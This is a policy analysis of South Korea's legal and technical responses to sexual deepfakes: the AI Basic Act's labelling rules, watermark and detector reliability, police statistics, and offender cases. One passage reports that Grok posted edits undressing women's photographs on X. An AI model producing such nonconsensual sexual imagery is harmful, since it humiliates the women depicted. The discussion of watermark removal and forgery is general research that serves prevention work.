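South Korea's AI Basic Act has no article specifically about open-weight releases. The list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) includes a long chapter on developing AI technology and its industry, and one article on the duty to ensure safety (Article 32).

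That duty applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Training the first Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time, which is less than a five-hundredth of that threshold even if the chips ran at top speed. Newer models need more computing power, but an image generator can stay far below the threshold and still do serious harm, such as producing fake nudes of a classmate.

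The act applies to conduct abroad that affects people in Korea, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, so a company cannot avoid it simply by publishing a model from another country. The act does not cover people who merely use what a model produces. They are subject to criminal law, where the deepfake offences cover altered pictures, videos and recordings. An add-on file that can generate nudes of a woman is not itself a picture, video or recording. Uploading one, like supplying a nudify tool, is therefore probably not a deepfake offence in itself.

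Kamachee and colleagues describe an April 2025 law in the US state of Arkansas that lets the attorney general sue the developer or provider of an image generator if it lacked reasonable safeguards and someone used it to make a deepfake. Korea could adopt a similar rule and also make it a crime to share a model built to make sexual images of a real person without her consent. Police could then act when someone shares such a model, even if no one has used it yet.

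## The case for watermarks and labels

The AI Basic Act barely addresses open-weight models, but it requires AI services to mark the pictures they produce. This requirement came out of the 2024 crisis. On 28 August that year, four days after the alert about "another Nth Room", science ministry official Kim Nam-chul told a forum that the bill would include a watermark rule for deepfakes and fake news, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. The Korea Times lists preventing deepfake crime among the act's key goals.

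People who favour labels point first to the harm a fake does when someone believes it. An employer who receives a nude picture of an employee may think it is real and force her out. If the picture were marked as AI-generated, he would know that the scene never happened. Labels also leave artists and shops free to use the same tools, which a strict filter may not. Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reported that the ministry calls watermarks "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes.

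Kim did not promise much, pointing out that Telegram had no servers in Korea, so the authorities could do little even when they knew of a violation. He also wanted schools to teach pupils to reject such conduct.

### Who has to label what

Article 31 of the act sets out the duty. A decree and ministry guidelines provide the details, though the International Association of Privacy Professionals notes that the guidelines are not legally binding. The rules are stricter for pictures that leave the service, because other people may then see them without knowing where they came from. The table is based on a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim.

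| AI output | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Anything a user views inside the service | Show a notice or logo on the screen |
| An ordinary image a user downloads or shares | Add a visible mark, or a hidden one plus at least one notice in text or speech |
| A realistic fake image a user downloads or shares | Add a mark that people can see |
| A realistic fake video a user downloads or shares | Show a mark throughout the video |

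Artistic works may carry a less obtrusive label. The rule on realistic fakes covers any image, sexual or not, that is hard to tell from a real one. A crude fake may therefore fall under the looser rule for ordinary images, even though one Seoul National University graduate developed post-traumatic stress disorder because of crude fakes.

The duty to label applies only to those who provide AI products or services to others. Shin & Kim give the example of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, who is a user and so has no duty to label them. The same is true of a pupil who sends a classmate's photograph to a Telegram bot, and of the friend who posts the result. Someone who runs an open-weight model for his own use probably has no duty either, since he isn't providing a service. The act doesn't penalise users for removing a mark. They may still be committing a crime under the deepfake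 offences, which apply whether or not the image is labelled.

The act also does little for the person in the picture. Its notices are for "users", meaning those who receive the AI service. A man who orders a fake is therefore entitled to be told that AI made it, even though he already knows this. The woman in it has no such right, and she benefits only if someone who might otherwise have believed the picture sees a mark on the exported file.

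Korea has considered labelling duties for people who publish AI images, but mainly in advertising. In April 2026 the Fair Trade Commission proposed that advertisers disclose when an AI-generated person recommends a product, according to a note by Shin & Kim. The commission was responding to fake doctors selling cosmetics and health foods. A similar duty for private individuals would do little to prevent acquaintance humiliation, because a man already risking seven years in prison will not add a label to avoid a fine.

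### Fines and the grace period

A company that leaves off a mark first receives an order to add it. If it ignores the order, the ministry can fine it up to 30 million won. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, argues that this sum means little to a medium-sized or large company and contrasts it with the EU's maximum of €35 million. That maximum applies to banned practices. The limit for breaking the EU's labelling rules is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, and €15 million is still more than 800 times Korea's maximum.

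The ministry has also suspended most investigations and fines for at least a year from 22 January 2026. Digital Today reports that during this period the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or human rights violations. Mass production of sexual deepfakes could plausibly qualify, so the grace period may not protect a service that does what Grok did.

On 8 December 2026, the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend the grace period beyond January, the Electronic Times reported. The government had not yet decided. The federation says the standards are still unclear. Smaller firms also seem unprepared, since only 2 percent of 101 start-ups surveyed had a plan and were working on it.

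The confusion is real. Jo Byeo-ri (2026) reports in *Gaps in Interpretation Throughout the AI Basic Act* that by September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 212 of them about the transparency rules. Companies complained that a hidden watermark was hardly worth using because they must add a notice anyway. A small firm that rents its model from a larger one may also be unable to embed a hidden watermark.

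Under a bill before South Korea's parliament, AI developers would add machine-readable marks, and the services built on their models would add visible ones, according to iNews24's *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labels* (2026). The EU already divides its duties in a similar way, and its labelling rules have applied since 2 August 2026. For victims, the machine-readable marks in the Korean bill matter more, because one developer could mark the output of thousands of apps.

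### How the act reaches foreign companies

The act covers foreign services with users in Korea. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign company without an office there must appoint a local representative if it meets any of these thresholds: total revenue of 1 trillion won in the previous year, AI revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in Korea. A company that the ministry has fined for disobeying an order may also need one.

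These thresholds suit companies like OpenAI or Google, but not a nudify bot. At the 650 won per image that the Hankyoreh found, a bot would have to sell more than 15 million images a year to reach 10 billion won in sales. The channel the newspaper tested had 227,000 users in total.

The bot's operator still has a legal duty to label the images, because the act covers individuals as well as companies, but the ministry would have to find him to enforce it. The Korea Times notes that even for large companies, the representative's listed tasks do not specifically include labelling deepfakes. Yeo Hyun-dong, a lawyer at Yoon & Yang, told the newspaper that the act has little force alone and needs to be backed by penalties in existing laws.

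### What a mark can prove

A visible mark is a logo or a line of text on the picture. A parent can understand it at a glance, without special software. But it is easy to remove, and anyone can add one. An offender could put an AI label on a genuine intimate video to make people doubt the woman who reports it.

The service adds a hidden watermark by making changes to the pixels that are too small to notice. The changes follow a secret pattern that a detector checks for. Suppose the pattern encodes 32 ones and zeros. An unmarked photograph has an even chance of matching each digit, so the odds of matching all 32 are about one in 4.3 billion. But ordinary sharing damages some digits, so a practical detector has to allow for errors. If it accepts any picture with at least 28 matches, the chance of a false alarm rises to about one in 100,000. Accepting fewer matches finds more damaged marks but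 also raises more false alarms.

With provenance metadata, the software writes a record of how it made or edited the file, computes a fingerprint of the contents, and signs both with a key that only the company holds. Anyone can use the company's public key to check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the picture or the record. The main standard comes from C2PA, a group that Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, Intel and others founded in 2021 and that Naver has since joined. Asia Business Daily reports that Google, OpenAI and Meta use either this standard or hidden marks of their own, while Samsung and SK Telecom put visible marks on AI images. Metadata can be lost because it is stored alongside the picture, and many services discard it when a user uploads a file.

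A valid hidden mark or signature is good evidence that a particular company's tool produced or edited the file. It does not identify the user or record whether the person in the picture consented, and it may not show which part of the picture is false. Brightening a real intimate photograph with an AI editor may leave the same mark as faking one. The absence of a mark proves almost nothing, because many tools add none.

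### A worked example

If a picture has no watermark or label, software can still look for traces that AI tends to leave, such as unnatural textures or lighting. How much to trust its results depends on how common fakes are among the pictures it checks.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 nude pictures, of which 1,000 are AI fakes of real women and the rest are genuine photographs. All the rates in this example are invented. A trace detector catches 80 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine photographs. Only 10 percent of the fakes carry a watermark, because most came from nudify tools that don't add one. A watermark check finds 90 percent of the marked fakes and wrongly flags one genuine photograph in 100,000. The table shows how both methods would perform on this platform and on a seized phone with 100 fakes and 100 genuine photographs.

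| Where and how | Fakes found | Fakes missed | Photographs wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged picture is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, trace detector | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Platform, watermark check | 90 | 910 | 1 | 99% |
| Phone, trace detector | 80 | 20 | 5 | 94% |
| Phone, watermark check | 9 | 91 | 0 | Nearly 100% |

The trace detector is equally accurate on the platform and on the phone, but most of the pictures it flags on the platform are genuine, because genuine photographs outnumber fakes there by 99 to one. When the watermark check flags a picture, it is almost always right, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine. On the phone, a picture that the check doesn't flag still has a 48 percent chance of being fake, compared with 50 percent before the check.

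### How well marks and detectors hold up

Hidden watermarks survive ordinary sharing better than metadata does, but a determined attacker can remove them. In a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, the winning team removed about 95 percent of the watermarks with almost no visible change to the pictures. Researchers have also forged hidden watermarks, so a court should not treat one as conclusive evidence.

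The contestants were experts, and most teenagers would not go to such trouble, which is a fair argument for marks on mainstream services. But a bot's operator needs no skill to avoid marks, because he can choose not to add them. Jeong Ju-yeon, a researcher at Startup Alliance, a Korean start-up support body, worries more broadly that companies may comply on paper with a duty that does little to prevent harm, particularly if labels disappear as content spreads.

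Trace detectors have trouble outside the laboratory. Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. Openly available detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on older test collections. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. Any detector needs constant retraining because image generators keep improving.

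### The detectors Korean police use

The National Police Agency announced its own deepfake detector in March 2024, a few months before the scandal. It had trained the software on 5.2 million data items from about 5,400 people, mostly Koreans, because foreign detectors were trained mainly on Western faces. The software takes five to ten minutes to analyse a video and, according to the police, detects about 80 percent of fakes. The police planned to use the results to guide investigations rather than as evidence, which is sensible at that error rate.

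In 2025 the National Forensic Service, the state laboratory that examines evidence for the police, began using a newer model that estimates how likely a file is to be fake and which parts of a video were altered. The interior ministry says the laboratory used it in 15 cases in the first two months, 13 involving the presidential election and two involving digital sex crimes. Neither agency has published results that would allow a direct comparison of the tools, such as how often each wrongly flags a genuine recording.

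Both tools suit elections better than acquaintance humiliation. When a video shows a candidate saying something outrageous, investigators urgently need to know whether it is real. In a humiliation room, the members' own messages usually make clear that the pictures are fake. Detectors that concentrate on faces may also struggle with nudified photographs, where only the body is fake.

Whether an image is real or fake also matters less now that sexual deepfakes carry the same legal penalties as secret filming. Prosecutors still have to charge the right offence, and a detector can help them do that, but victims no longer need one for their cases to be taken seriously. Police need account records to identify the offender, and the support centre needs software that finds copies of the image, real or fake, to limit its spread.

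### What a label leaves untouched

The main objection to labels is that they show viewers whether a picture is real but don't address the wrong of making it without the woman's consent. Members of the *gyeopjiin* rooms had supplied the photographs themselves, so they would not have needed a label to know the pictures were fake. A picture labeled "made by AI" could also humiliate a woman just as much as an unlabeled one.

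Two episodes come close to testing this. The bots of 2024 put a watermark on their cheaper images and removed it for customers who paid more. The watermark was meant to sell upgrades, and it does not seem to have discouraged anyone from using the bots. On X, Grok posted its edits of women's photographs from its own account, so anyone who saw them could tell they were made by AI. The women still objected, because strangers had used Grok to undress them in public.

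A label might even make some people less sympathetic to the victim. Those who think a fake is harmless because the body is not the woman's own could treat the label as proof. In Korean criminal law, Article 14-2 makes no exception for labeled images.

Lee similarly criticises the AI Basic Act for failing to protect the women shown in sexual deepfakes, since a company could comply with it and still generate these images. Labels can work alongside Korea's criminal laws on sexual deepfakes, but the act's labelling duty is a weaker safeguard than a duty to refuse to generate them.

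### How marks could still help victims

Defenders of watermarks and labels can accept all this and still argue that these marks are most useful to platforms, police, and people outside the chat room whom an offender tries to deceive, rather than to the room's members.

Unlike hash matching, a hidden watermark can help a platform catch a new fake the first time someone uploads it. Most AI images are harmless, so a mark alone does not justify deleting a picture. But a platform could also run software that recognises nudity, hold back any marked picture it flags, and ask the uploader to show that the subject consented. Companies would have to share their detectors, because one company generally cannot read another's watermark. Korea's act requires services to add marks but does not require platforms to look for them, so for now the benefit depends on voluntary cooperation.

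Police could use a mark to find out which service made an image, then ask that company for the user's records. Such records led police to Kim Nok-wan, although they came from Telegram, not an AI company. The label that Korean law requires may not help, because it only has to disclose that AI made the picture. Requiring a machine-readable mark that names the service would be more useful. Adding a code for each user would help police even more, but it would also let companies and governments trace satirists and whistleblowers. A reasonable compromise would be to identify only the service in the mark and require court approval to obtain the user's records.

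The third use is to prove to other people that a picture is fake. In January 2026, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *WIRED* used Google's hidden watermark to check a widely shared picture of him in custody and concluded that it was probably fake. A woman whose former boyfriend threatens to send a fake to her employer could use the same kind of check, and the threat might frighten her less if she could show her employer the result first.

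No published case, in Korea or elsewhere, appears to show a watermark helping a victim of a sexual deepfake in any of these ways. Police may have used one without saying so, but the more likely reason is that the tools used to make most of these images do not add reliable marks. As marks become standard on mainstream services, they should help more often with images made there, and perhaps drive some casual offenders away from those services.

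Relying on this kind of proof is risky because people who expect AI pictures to carry a mark may assume that an unmarked picture is real. The most convincing fakes will then come from the worst tools, which add no mark, and a victim could be asked for evidence that does not exist. Sharing a genuine intimate picture without consent is just as much a violation, so schools and employers should act on a complaint without first asking the victim to prove that the picture is fake.

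## Did the abuse fall after the 2024 reforms?

Official figures conflict on whether the abuse fell after the 2024 reforms. Police recorded 1,176 sexual deepfake offences between January and October 2026, 26 percent fewer than the 1,603 in the same months of 2025 (Kim A-rin, 2026, *Police Arrest 3,430 for Cyber Sexual Violence*). But the content regulator had received 17,378 deepfake sex videos by the end of August, more than in all of 2025, according to The Korea Herald.

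Two police statements also seem to conflict, but they could both be true. In June 2026 the national police said deepfake crimes were falling, while Seoul Shinmun reported that police at Amnesty's forum in August described a sharp rise. The forum's figures, as Jung gives them, came from a crackdown that ended in October 2025. The June statement compared the six months after the crackdown with the same period a year earlier. The conflict between the police and the regulator is harder to resolve.

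The table shows the main yearly counts of sexual deepfakes. A dash means the sources give no comparable figure. Police run their crackdown from November to October, so the 2025 crackdown began in November 2024.

| What it counts | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences in police crime statistics | – | 259 | 170 | 168 | 550 | – | – |
| Reports to police | – | 156 | 160 | 180 | 964 (to 25 October) | – | – |
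| Offences recorded in the crackdown | – | – | – | – | – | 1,553 | 1,168 |
| People arrested | – | – | – | – | 506 (to 25 October) | 1,438 | – |
| Videos sent to the regulator | 473 | 1,913 | 3,574 | 7,187 | 23,109 | 15,808 | 17,378 (to August) |
| People the support centre helped | – | – | 212 | – | About 1,380 or 1,807 | 1,616 | – |

### Checking the police figures

The first two rows are inconsistent for 2024. Baek and Park give 964 reports for the whole year, but The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* (2024) shows that police had already received that many by late October. The full-year number must be higher, yet the crime statistics record only 550 offences.

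Other outlets have printed similarly low totals for 2024. Yoon (2025), in *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*, reports 548, and Edaily reported 565. These totals are close but don't all come from one series, since Yoon reports 52 offences for 2022 and Baek and Park report 170. Police may file fakes of minors under the child-protection law, but they did so with only 274 offences in the 2025 crackdown, probably too few to explain the gap. Comparing the 565 with the 1,553 doesn't show that the crime nearly tripled in a year.

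The 274 is the difference between two totals in Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), which gives 1,553 offences under the deepfake articles and 1,827 when fakes of minors are included. Fakes of minors cannot have been counted twice in the published totals, because the four categories of online sexual offence add up to exactly 4,413, the number police recorded. The Korea Herald's report on the same crackdown, however, says police counted them in two categories.

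The November 2026 announcement also gives a higher count for ten months of 2026 (1,176) than for the whole crackdown year that includes them (1,168), which is impossible if both use the same definition. The 2025 figures have the same problem, with 1,603 for ten months and 1,553 for the crackdown year. The ten-month counts may include fakes of minors, since including them raises the 2025 crackdown-year count to 1,827, which is more than 1,603.

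The definition makes little difference to the trend. The crackdown figures fell by 25 percent and the ten-month figures by 27 percent (police reported 26 percent). The 2026 crackdown started 16 days later in the year than the previous one. If its figures cover only the crackdown period, adjusting for the missing days reduces the 25 percent fall to 21 percent.

The support centre's figures don't show whether the abuse fell, because its two totals for 2024 imply opposite trends and it has no figure for 2026 yet. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 3,557 for Cyber Sexual Violence* reports that police helped victims get support from the centre in 28,356 cases during the 2025 crackdown. Financial News gives this as the number of victims, but it must be the number of cases, since the centre helped only 10,637 people in all of 2025.

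### How recorded crime can rise while abuse falls

Police can record a deepfake only if somebody discovers it and the police then learn of it. The number they record is therefore the number of incidents, times the share discovered, times the share of those discoveries that reach the police. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Year | Incidents | Share discovered | Share of those reaching police | Offences recorded |
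|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a scandal | 20,000 | 10% | 30% | 600 |
| Year after the scandal | 15,000 | 20% | 50% | 1,500 |
| Following year, if abuse falls | 11,520 | 20% | 50% | 1,152 |
| Following year, if abuse rises | 18,000 | 16% | 40% | 1,152 |

In the year after the scandal, recorded crime rises by 150 percent even though abuse falls by a quarter, because more women check whether they are victims and more of them go to the police. A year later, police record 1,152 offences whether abuse has fallen by 23 percent or risen by 20 percent, so a reader cannot tell from the last column alone which happened.

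Korea's reforms affected every part of this calculation. Undercover powers help police find fakes that no victim knows about, publicity encourages victims to report, and the new offences made more acts count as incidents.

### Why 2025 was so high

Police received about 1.9 reports a day in 2024 before their special crackdown began on 28 August. Over the next four weeks, the daily rate was almost seven times as high, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day*. In the month to 25 October, it fell to about five a day. Offenders can't have changed their behaviour that much within weeks, so most of the rise and fall must reflect publicity and public alarm.

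Baek and Park's figures for Gyeonggi suggest the same. The province's response team took 133 reports between 26 August and 27 September 2024, but its support centre helped only 95 deepfake victims in the whole year. Many people who contacted the team were probably worried that a deepfake of them existed but had not found one.

Deepfakes made up 30 of the 786 online sexual offence cases that police solved in a four-month crackdown in 2022, or 3.8 percent, according to Hanguk Beomnyul Ilbo. In the 2025 crackdown they made up 35 percent of recorded offences. Some of the rise must be real, because the bots had made fakes cheap and easy to produce, but the law had also become broader.

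The Korea Herald reported at the time that police attributed the rise in arrests partly to better AI and partly to the wider law. When deepfake offences fell in 2026, police credited stricter law and intensive policing. *1,506 Arrested for Cyber Sexual Violence* (Jang Ha-yeong, 2026) reports their claim that these measures had firmly established that deepfakes are a serious crime that always leads to punishment. The police may be right, but they were judging their own work and published no evidence of what offenders believed.

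### Is the fall in 2026 real?

Comparing 2025 with 2026 is better than comparing either with earlier years, because the new offences were in force throughout both crackdowns. If deepfake cases had fallen only because victims became less willing to report or police lost interest, other online sexual offences would probably have fallen too.

| Offences recorded | 2025 crackdown | 2026 crackdown | Change |
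|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 1,553 | 1,168 | −25% |
| Sexual exploitation material of minors | 1,513 | 1,314 | −13% |
| Secret filming | 857 | 1,115 | +30% |
| Other illegal sexual videos | 490 | 814 | +66% |
| Total | 4,413 | 4,411 | No change |

Secret filming is the most useful comparison because parliament did not make it a new crime in 2024 and the same police units investigate both offences. Secret filming rose while deepfakes fell, so a general decline in reporting is unlikely to explain the fall. However, some cases involve both real and fake images, and a change in how officers classify them could move offences from one category to the other.

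Police were also searching harder. They carried out 879 undercover operations in the 2026 crackdown, and Kim A-rin reports that they started about 243 percent more than a year earlier. *Undercover Investigations Up 246%* (Jang Yu-ha, 2026) reported a similar increase for the first six months. The operations led to 877 arrests, 181 in the first six months and 696 afterward. The low number of arrests in the spring therefore seems to have reflected unfinished investigations. By the end of October, undercover work accounted for about a quarter of all arrests in the crackdown, up from 12 percent at the halfway point.

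If the amount of abuse stays the same, more undercover work should uncover more deepfakes, so a fall in the number found despite this work is stronger evidence that abuse declined than a fall without it. But police have not said how many of the operations concerned deepfakes, and many may have targeted other material.

The risk of arrest had also risen, which supports the police's explanation. In the 2025 crackdown, police solved 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake cases (80 percent), compared with the 48 percent that Gong reported for 2023. Some of the solved cases may date from earlier years, but an increase this large gives offenders good reason to be more afraid of arrest.

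The best alternative explanation for the fall in recorded offences is a backlog of old cases. Some rooms had been open since 2020, and the scandal led women to discover and report fakes that were years old. If police recorded 900 new offences every year, plus 700 old ones in 2025 and 270 old ones in 2026, the total would fall from 1,600 to 1,170, almost exactly as it did in Korea, without any decline in new abuse. Police could test this by publishing when offenders made the images as well as when police recorded the offences.

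A case in the 2026 crackdown shows how much the timing of an investigation can affect annual arrest counts. From 2023 until February 2026, a man in his twenties advertised on social media that he would make deepfakes of customers' acquaintances. Police arrested him and 112 men who had sent him photographs and bought the results. If police had found the advertisement a year earlier, many of those 113 arrests would have counted towards 2025.

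Some of the fall is probably real, since deepfakes declined while police searched harder and secret filming rose. But the fall started from an unusually high year. Police recorded about 3.9 deepfake offences a day in the first ten months of 2026, down from 5.3 a year earlier but still about twice the 1.9 reports a day they received before the crackdown of August 2024. Reports and recorded offences are not quite the same, and the law is broader now, so the abuse hasn't necessarily doubled. But the police figures give no reason to think it has dropped below its level before the scandal.

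Even if the abuse really fell, yearly totals would not show which reform worked, because the higher penalties, Telegram's cooperation with police and the special lessons in schools all began between October and December 2024.

### Why the regulator received more videos

The regulator counts pieces of content, whereas police count offences. If one fake of a singer appears on 50 websites, the regulator may record 50 cases and police may record one or none. The police officer from Dongdaemun had about 2,600 deepfakes on his devices. Better tools let one offender make more fakes, so the number of fakes can rise while the number of offenders falls.

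Celebrities may account for much of the difference. As an invented example, suppose 100 women are victims of people they know, and each woman's fake appears on two public sites, while 20 singers each have fakes on 50 sites. The regulator could receive 1,200 cases. If the number of women halves and the singers' fakes double, it could receive 2,100, or 75 percent more. The published caseload doesn't separate celebrities from private individuals or new fakes from reposts. The regulator's figures would be much more useful if it published both breakdowns.

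The reforms also created work for the regulator. Since October 2024, the child-protection law has required police to ask the regulator to remove sexual exploitation material of minors, according to Baek and Park. NewsTomato reports that police requested the removal or blocking of 36,135 items during the whole 2025 crackdown and 37,687 in the first six months of the next crackdown. These requests cover real images as well as fakes. The rate of requests roughly doubled in a year, which could explain much of the regulator's increase even if abuse did not grow.

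The trend is harder to interpret because the regulator went ten months without a working membership. The Korea Herald describes the figures as videos received for review, but Baek and Park report almost identical figures for 2021 to 2024 as requests the regulator made to delete or block videos. If the figures count those requests, the stoppage may have moved cases from 2025 into 2026.

Combining 2025 and 2026 reduces this problem. From January 2025 to August 2026, the regulator handled or received an average of about 1,660 deepfake videos a month, 14 percent fewer than in 2024. But the monthly average for 2026 alone was about 2,170, higher than in 2024, and would produce a record total of roughly 26,000 if it continued to December. The regulator's figures are therefore good evidence that sexual deepfakes remain widespread on the public internet, but weak evidence that more women are becoming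 victims.

### Are fewer of the offenders teenagers?

Teenagers made up 81 percent of the deepfake suspects police caught between January and 25 October 2024. The Korea Herald put their share at 61.8 percent in the 2025 crackdown, and Kim A-rin put it at 59 percent in 2026. The number of teenage suspects still more than doubled between the first two counts, from 411 to 895, so the falling share doesn't show progress among schoolchildren. It fell because the number of adults caught grew faster, perhaps through the new offences of buying and possessing fakes. The teenage share had also been as low as 61 percent in one year before 2024.

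Teenagers' share of the people arrested for online sexual offences of all kinds fell from 47.6 percent in the 2025 crackdown to 44 percent in 2026. But the 47.6 percent figure doesn't match the counts Jung reports with it. Of the 3,557 people arrested, 1,761 were teenagers, which is 49.5 percent.

Police may have calculated the 2025 percentages from a total larger than the number of arrests, as they did in the half-year figures for 2026. For that half-year, NewsTomato reports 1,506 arrests, but its figures for five age groups add up to 1,541, the total police used for the percentages. If they did the same in 2025, the 1,761 teenagers were 47.6 percent of about 3,700 suspects. Police may have counted some people more than once, or included suspects they did not formally arrest. Either way, teenagers were close to half of the total.

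### What a survey could add

A victimisation survey asks a random sample of people whether they have been victims of abuse, so it can include victims who never went to the police. Repeating the survey with the same questions could show whether abuse had fallen, even if reporting had changed. It would miss women who don't know that fakes of them exist, unless it also asked people whether they had made or seen such fakes.

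Korea has surveys that partly cover deepfake abuse. The gender equality ministry's 2025 survey on sexual violence can be compared with its 2022 survey, but it combines fake and real images and leaves out schoolchildren. Baek and Park cite a figure of 40.8 percent for young people's experience of digital sex crime in 2023. Their footnote shows that this figure covers online abuse in general, including insults and exclusion, so it is a poor measure of deepfake abuse. They also cite a 2024 study by Jeon Yun-jeong, who called for a dedicated survey of digital sex crimes and separate statistics on them.

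The education ministry's survey of November 2024 is the most promising baseline because it asked pupils specifically about deepfakes. It found that 2.8 percent of 2,145 pupils, or about 60, had been victims. That sample is so small that if the true share has since fallen by a quarter, to 2.1 percent, even a very large second survey could barely distinguish the change from chance. Two random samples of about 10,000 pupils each would usually detect a fall of that size. The ministry would therefore do better to start a larger series of surveys now than to rely on its 2024 result.

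Comparing Korea with a similar country that had not changed its laws would help show whether the reforms caused any fall. Suppose surveys found that the share of teenagers who had been victims fell from 3 to 2 percent in Korea and from 3 to 2.5 percent in the other country. Then about half of Korea's improvement would probably have happened without the reforms. The comparison would especially help separate the effect of Korean law from that of Telegram's new policy, which affected many countries at once.

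The police compare Korea's figures only with those from earlier years. Security Hero's 2023 study compared nationalities, and Baek and Park report that Americans were a distant second to Koreans, at 20 percent of the people in the fakes. Repeating that study could show whether Korean women are still so overrepresented in fakes on pornography sites, but it would show little about fakes that classmates share in closed chat rooms.

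## Does closing one tool stop offenders or send them to another?

People who favour refusals, limits on open-weight models or tougher rules for platforms expect some offenders to give up when a tool disappears, while sceptics expect them to find another quickly. Who is right depends partly on which tools offenders were using, and there is little public information about that in Korea.

### What Korean offenders used

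Telegram bots were the most visible tool in 2024, but offenders also got fakes in other ways. The police officer from Dongdaemun allegedly used AI apps. Other offenders paid someone to make the fakes, including the 112 customers of a man who took orders on social media.

Some offenders may have used general AI services. In September 2026 a Seoul court fined a 53-year-old district official 6 million won for pictures of a colleague. He had downloaded her photograph from the office's staff chart, used generative AI to make the two of them look like a couple, and posted the results on his profile four times. Park Jeong-min (2026), in *Colleague's Face Combined by AI 'Like a Lover'*, reports that he denied the pictures could cause sexual shame. The judge replied that they could do so without showing bare skin, and that close-fitting clothes revealing the shape of the body could be enough. A filter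 that checks only for nudity would probably have let these pictures through.

Sometimes the offender needs no tool at all. Prosecutors in Incheon indicted a high school student for sending a deepfake image of a teenage girl to her friend. He had received the image from an unidentified man online, according to Daum News' *Prosecutors indict teenager for possession and distribution of deepfake image*. Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, describes four teenagers who falsely told victims that fake videos of them were already circulating, and used this lie to pressure them into making 79 real explicit recordings in ten months.

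The underlying model is usually unknown. Reports on the official and the 15-year-old mention only "generative AI" or cheap AI tools. Kim Dong-hyun (2026), in *Student Who Made Over 1,000 Deepfakes With Colleagues' Faces*, writes that a graduate student used "AI" to make 1,141 fakes of seven people, including colleagues in his laboratory. None of the three reports names a product or model.

Prosecutors have little reason to find out which tool an offender used, because the offence is altering the picture, whatever the software. Baek and Park note that the legal term for these images covers everything from simple editing to AI. This broad definition helps in court, but it means that crime statistics do not separate people who used a bot from people who used a photo editor. Police examine suspects' phones, so they could probably publish a count of the tools they find.

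### Three cases and four safeguards

The 15-year-old made 590 sexual deepfake videos of female celebrities and ran three Telegram channels with more than 800 users. A mainstream video service could have detected a famous face and blocked the request, but someone prepared to make 590 videos would probably have looked for another tool. Limits on open-weight models might have hindered him more than they would most Korean offenders, because the ready-made likeness files for these models mainly depict well-known women. But he may not have used such files, since older face-swapping software can put a celebrity's face into an existing pornographic video.

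His channels were easier to disrupt. If Telegram had deleted them, he could have opened new ones within minutes, but he would have had to attract his audience again. Other teenagers had audiences on Telegram too. Daum News' *Teenagers arrested for trading deepfake sex videos of celebrities* reports that three of them sold about 1,380 videos of more than 20 celebrities there between November and the following July.

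The second case concerns a man in his twenties whom prosecutors charged in 2026. They allege that he posted photographs of his former partner in a Telegram room and ordered deepfakes of her 19 times. He also allegedly used a hacking app to get photographs, then threatened her and distributed material, Seoul Shinmun reported. By this account someone else made the images, so an AI service's refusal could have helped only if the maker depended on a service that refused such requests. Closing the room would have cut the man off from his supplier, but after ordering 19 times he would probably have looked for another.

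In the third case, a middle school pupil put five teachers' faces on nude photographs and posted them on social media. The pupil also made fakes of six other people, including middle school girls, and shared them in a Telegram room, according to Seoul Shinmun's *Teenager Who Made Deepfakes of Teachers Jailed* (2026). An Incheon court sentenced the pupil to prison. According to Seoul Shinmun's *Teenager Put Five Teachers' Faces on Nude Photos* (2026), the court called the crime very serious because the victims' real names, school and contact details had been exposed.

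The first two rows of the table contain reported facts. All the answers in the rows below are inferred from them, because no court or police force has tested what a safeguard would have done.

| | 590 celebrity videos | 19 ordered fakes | Teachers and pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the images (reported) | The offender | Someone he asked through a Telegram room | The offender |
| Where they went (reported) | Three Telegram channels | The offender, who allegedly used threats and distributed material | Social media and a Telegram room |
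| Refusal (inference) | Might have slowed him | Only if the maker's service refused | Best chance of stopping the offence, if the pupil used a mainstream app |
| Open-weight limit (inference) | Might have slowed him, if he used likeness files | Might have made the maker's work harder | Little effect |
| Watermark (inference) | No effect on an audience that wanted fakes | Might have helped her prove the images were fake | Might have helped social media sites catch the teachers' pictures |
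| Platform enforcement (inference) | Would have cost him his audience for a time | Might have cost him one supplier | Could have shortened the time the teachers' pictures were public |

The graduate student's lawyer told the appeal court that there was no sign the student had distributed the images. If that is right, platforms had nothing to remove, and only a refusal or a limit on the tool could have prevented the 1,141 fakes.

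### From Telegram to Signal

Some offenders moved from Telegram to other apps when it began giving user data to Korean police in late 2024. The Korea Times named Signal as the main alternative, along with SimpleX Chat and Viber, but did not report how many people had moved.

Offenders kept using Telegram. In November 2025, Moon still called it a key hub for illegal content, and the Dongdaemun officer allegedly shared deepfakes there until April 2026. But those who stayed took a greater risk. After arresting two teenagers over one Telegram room in late 2024, police in Daejeon set out to identify its roughly 200 members.

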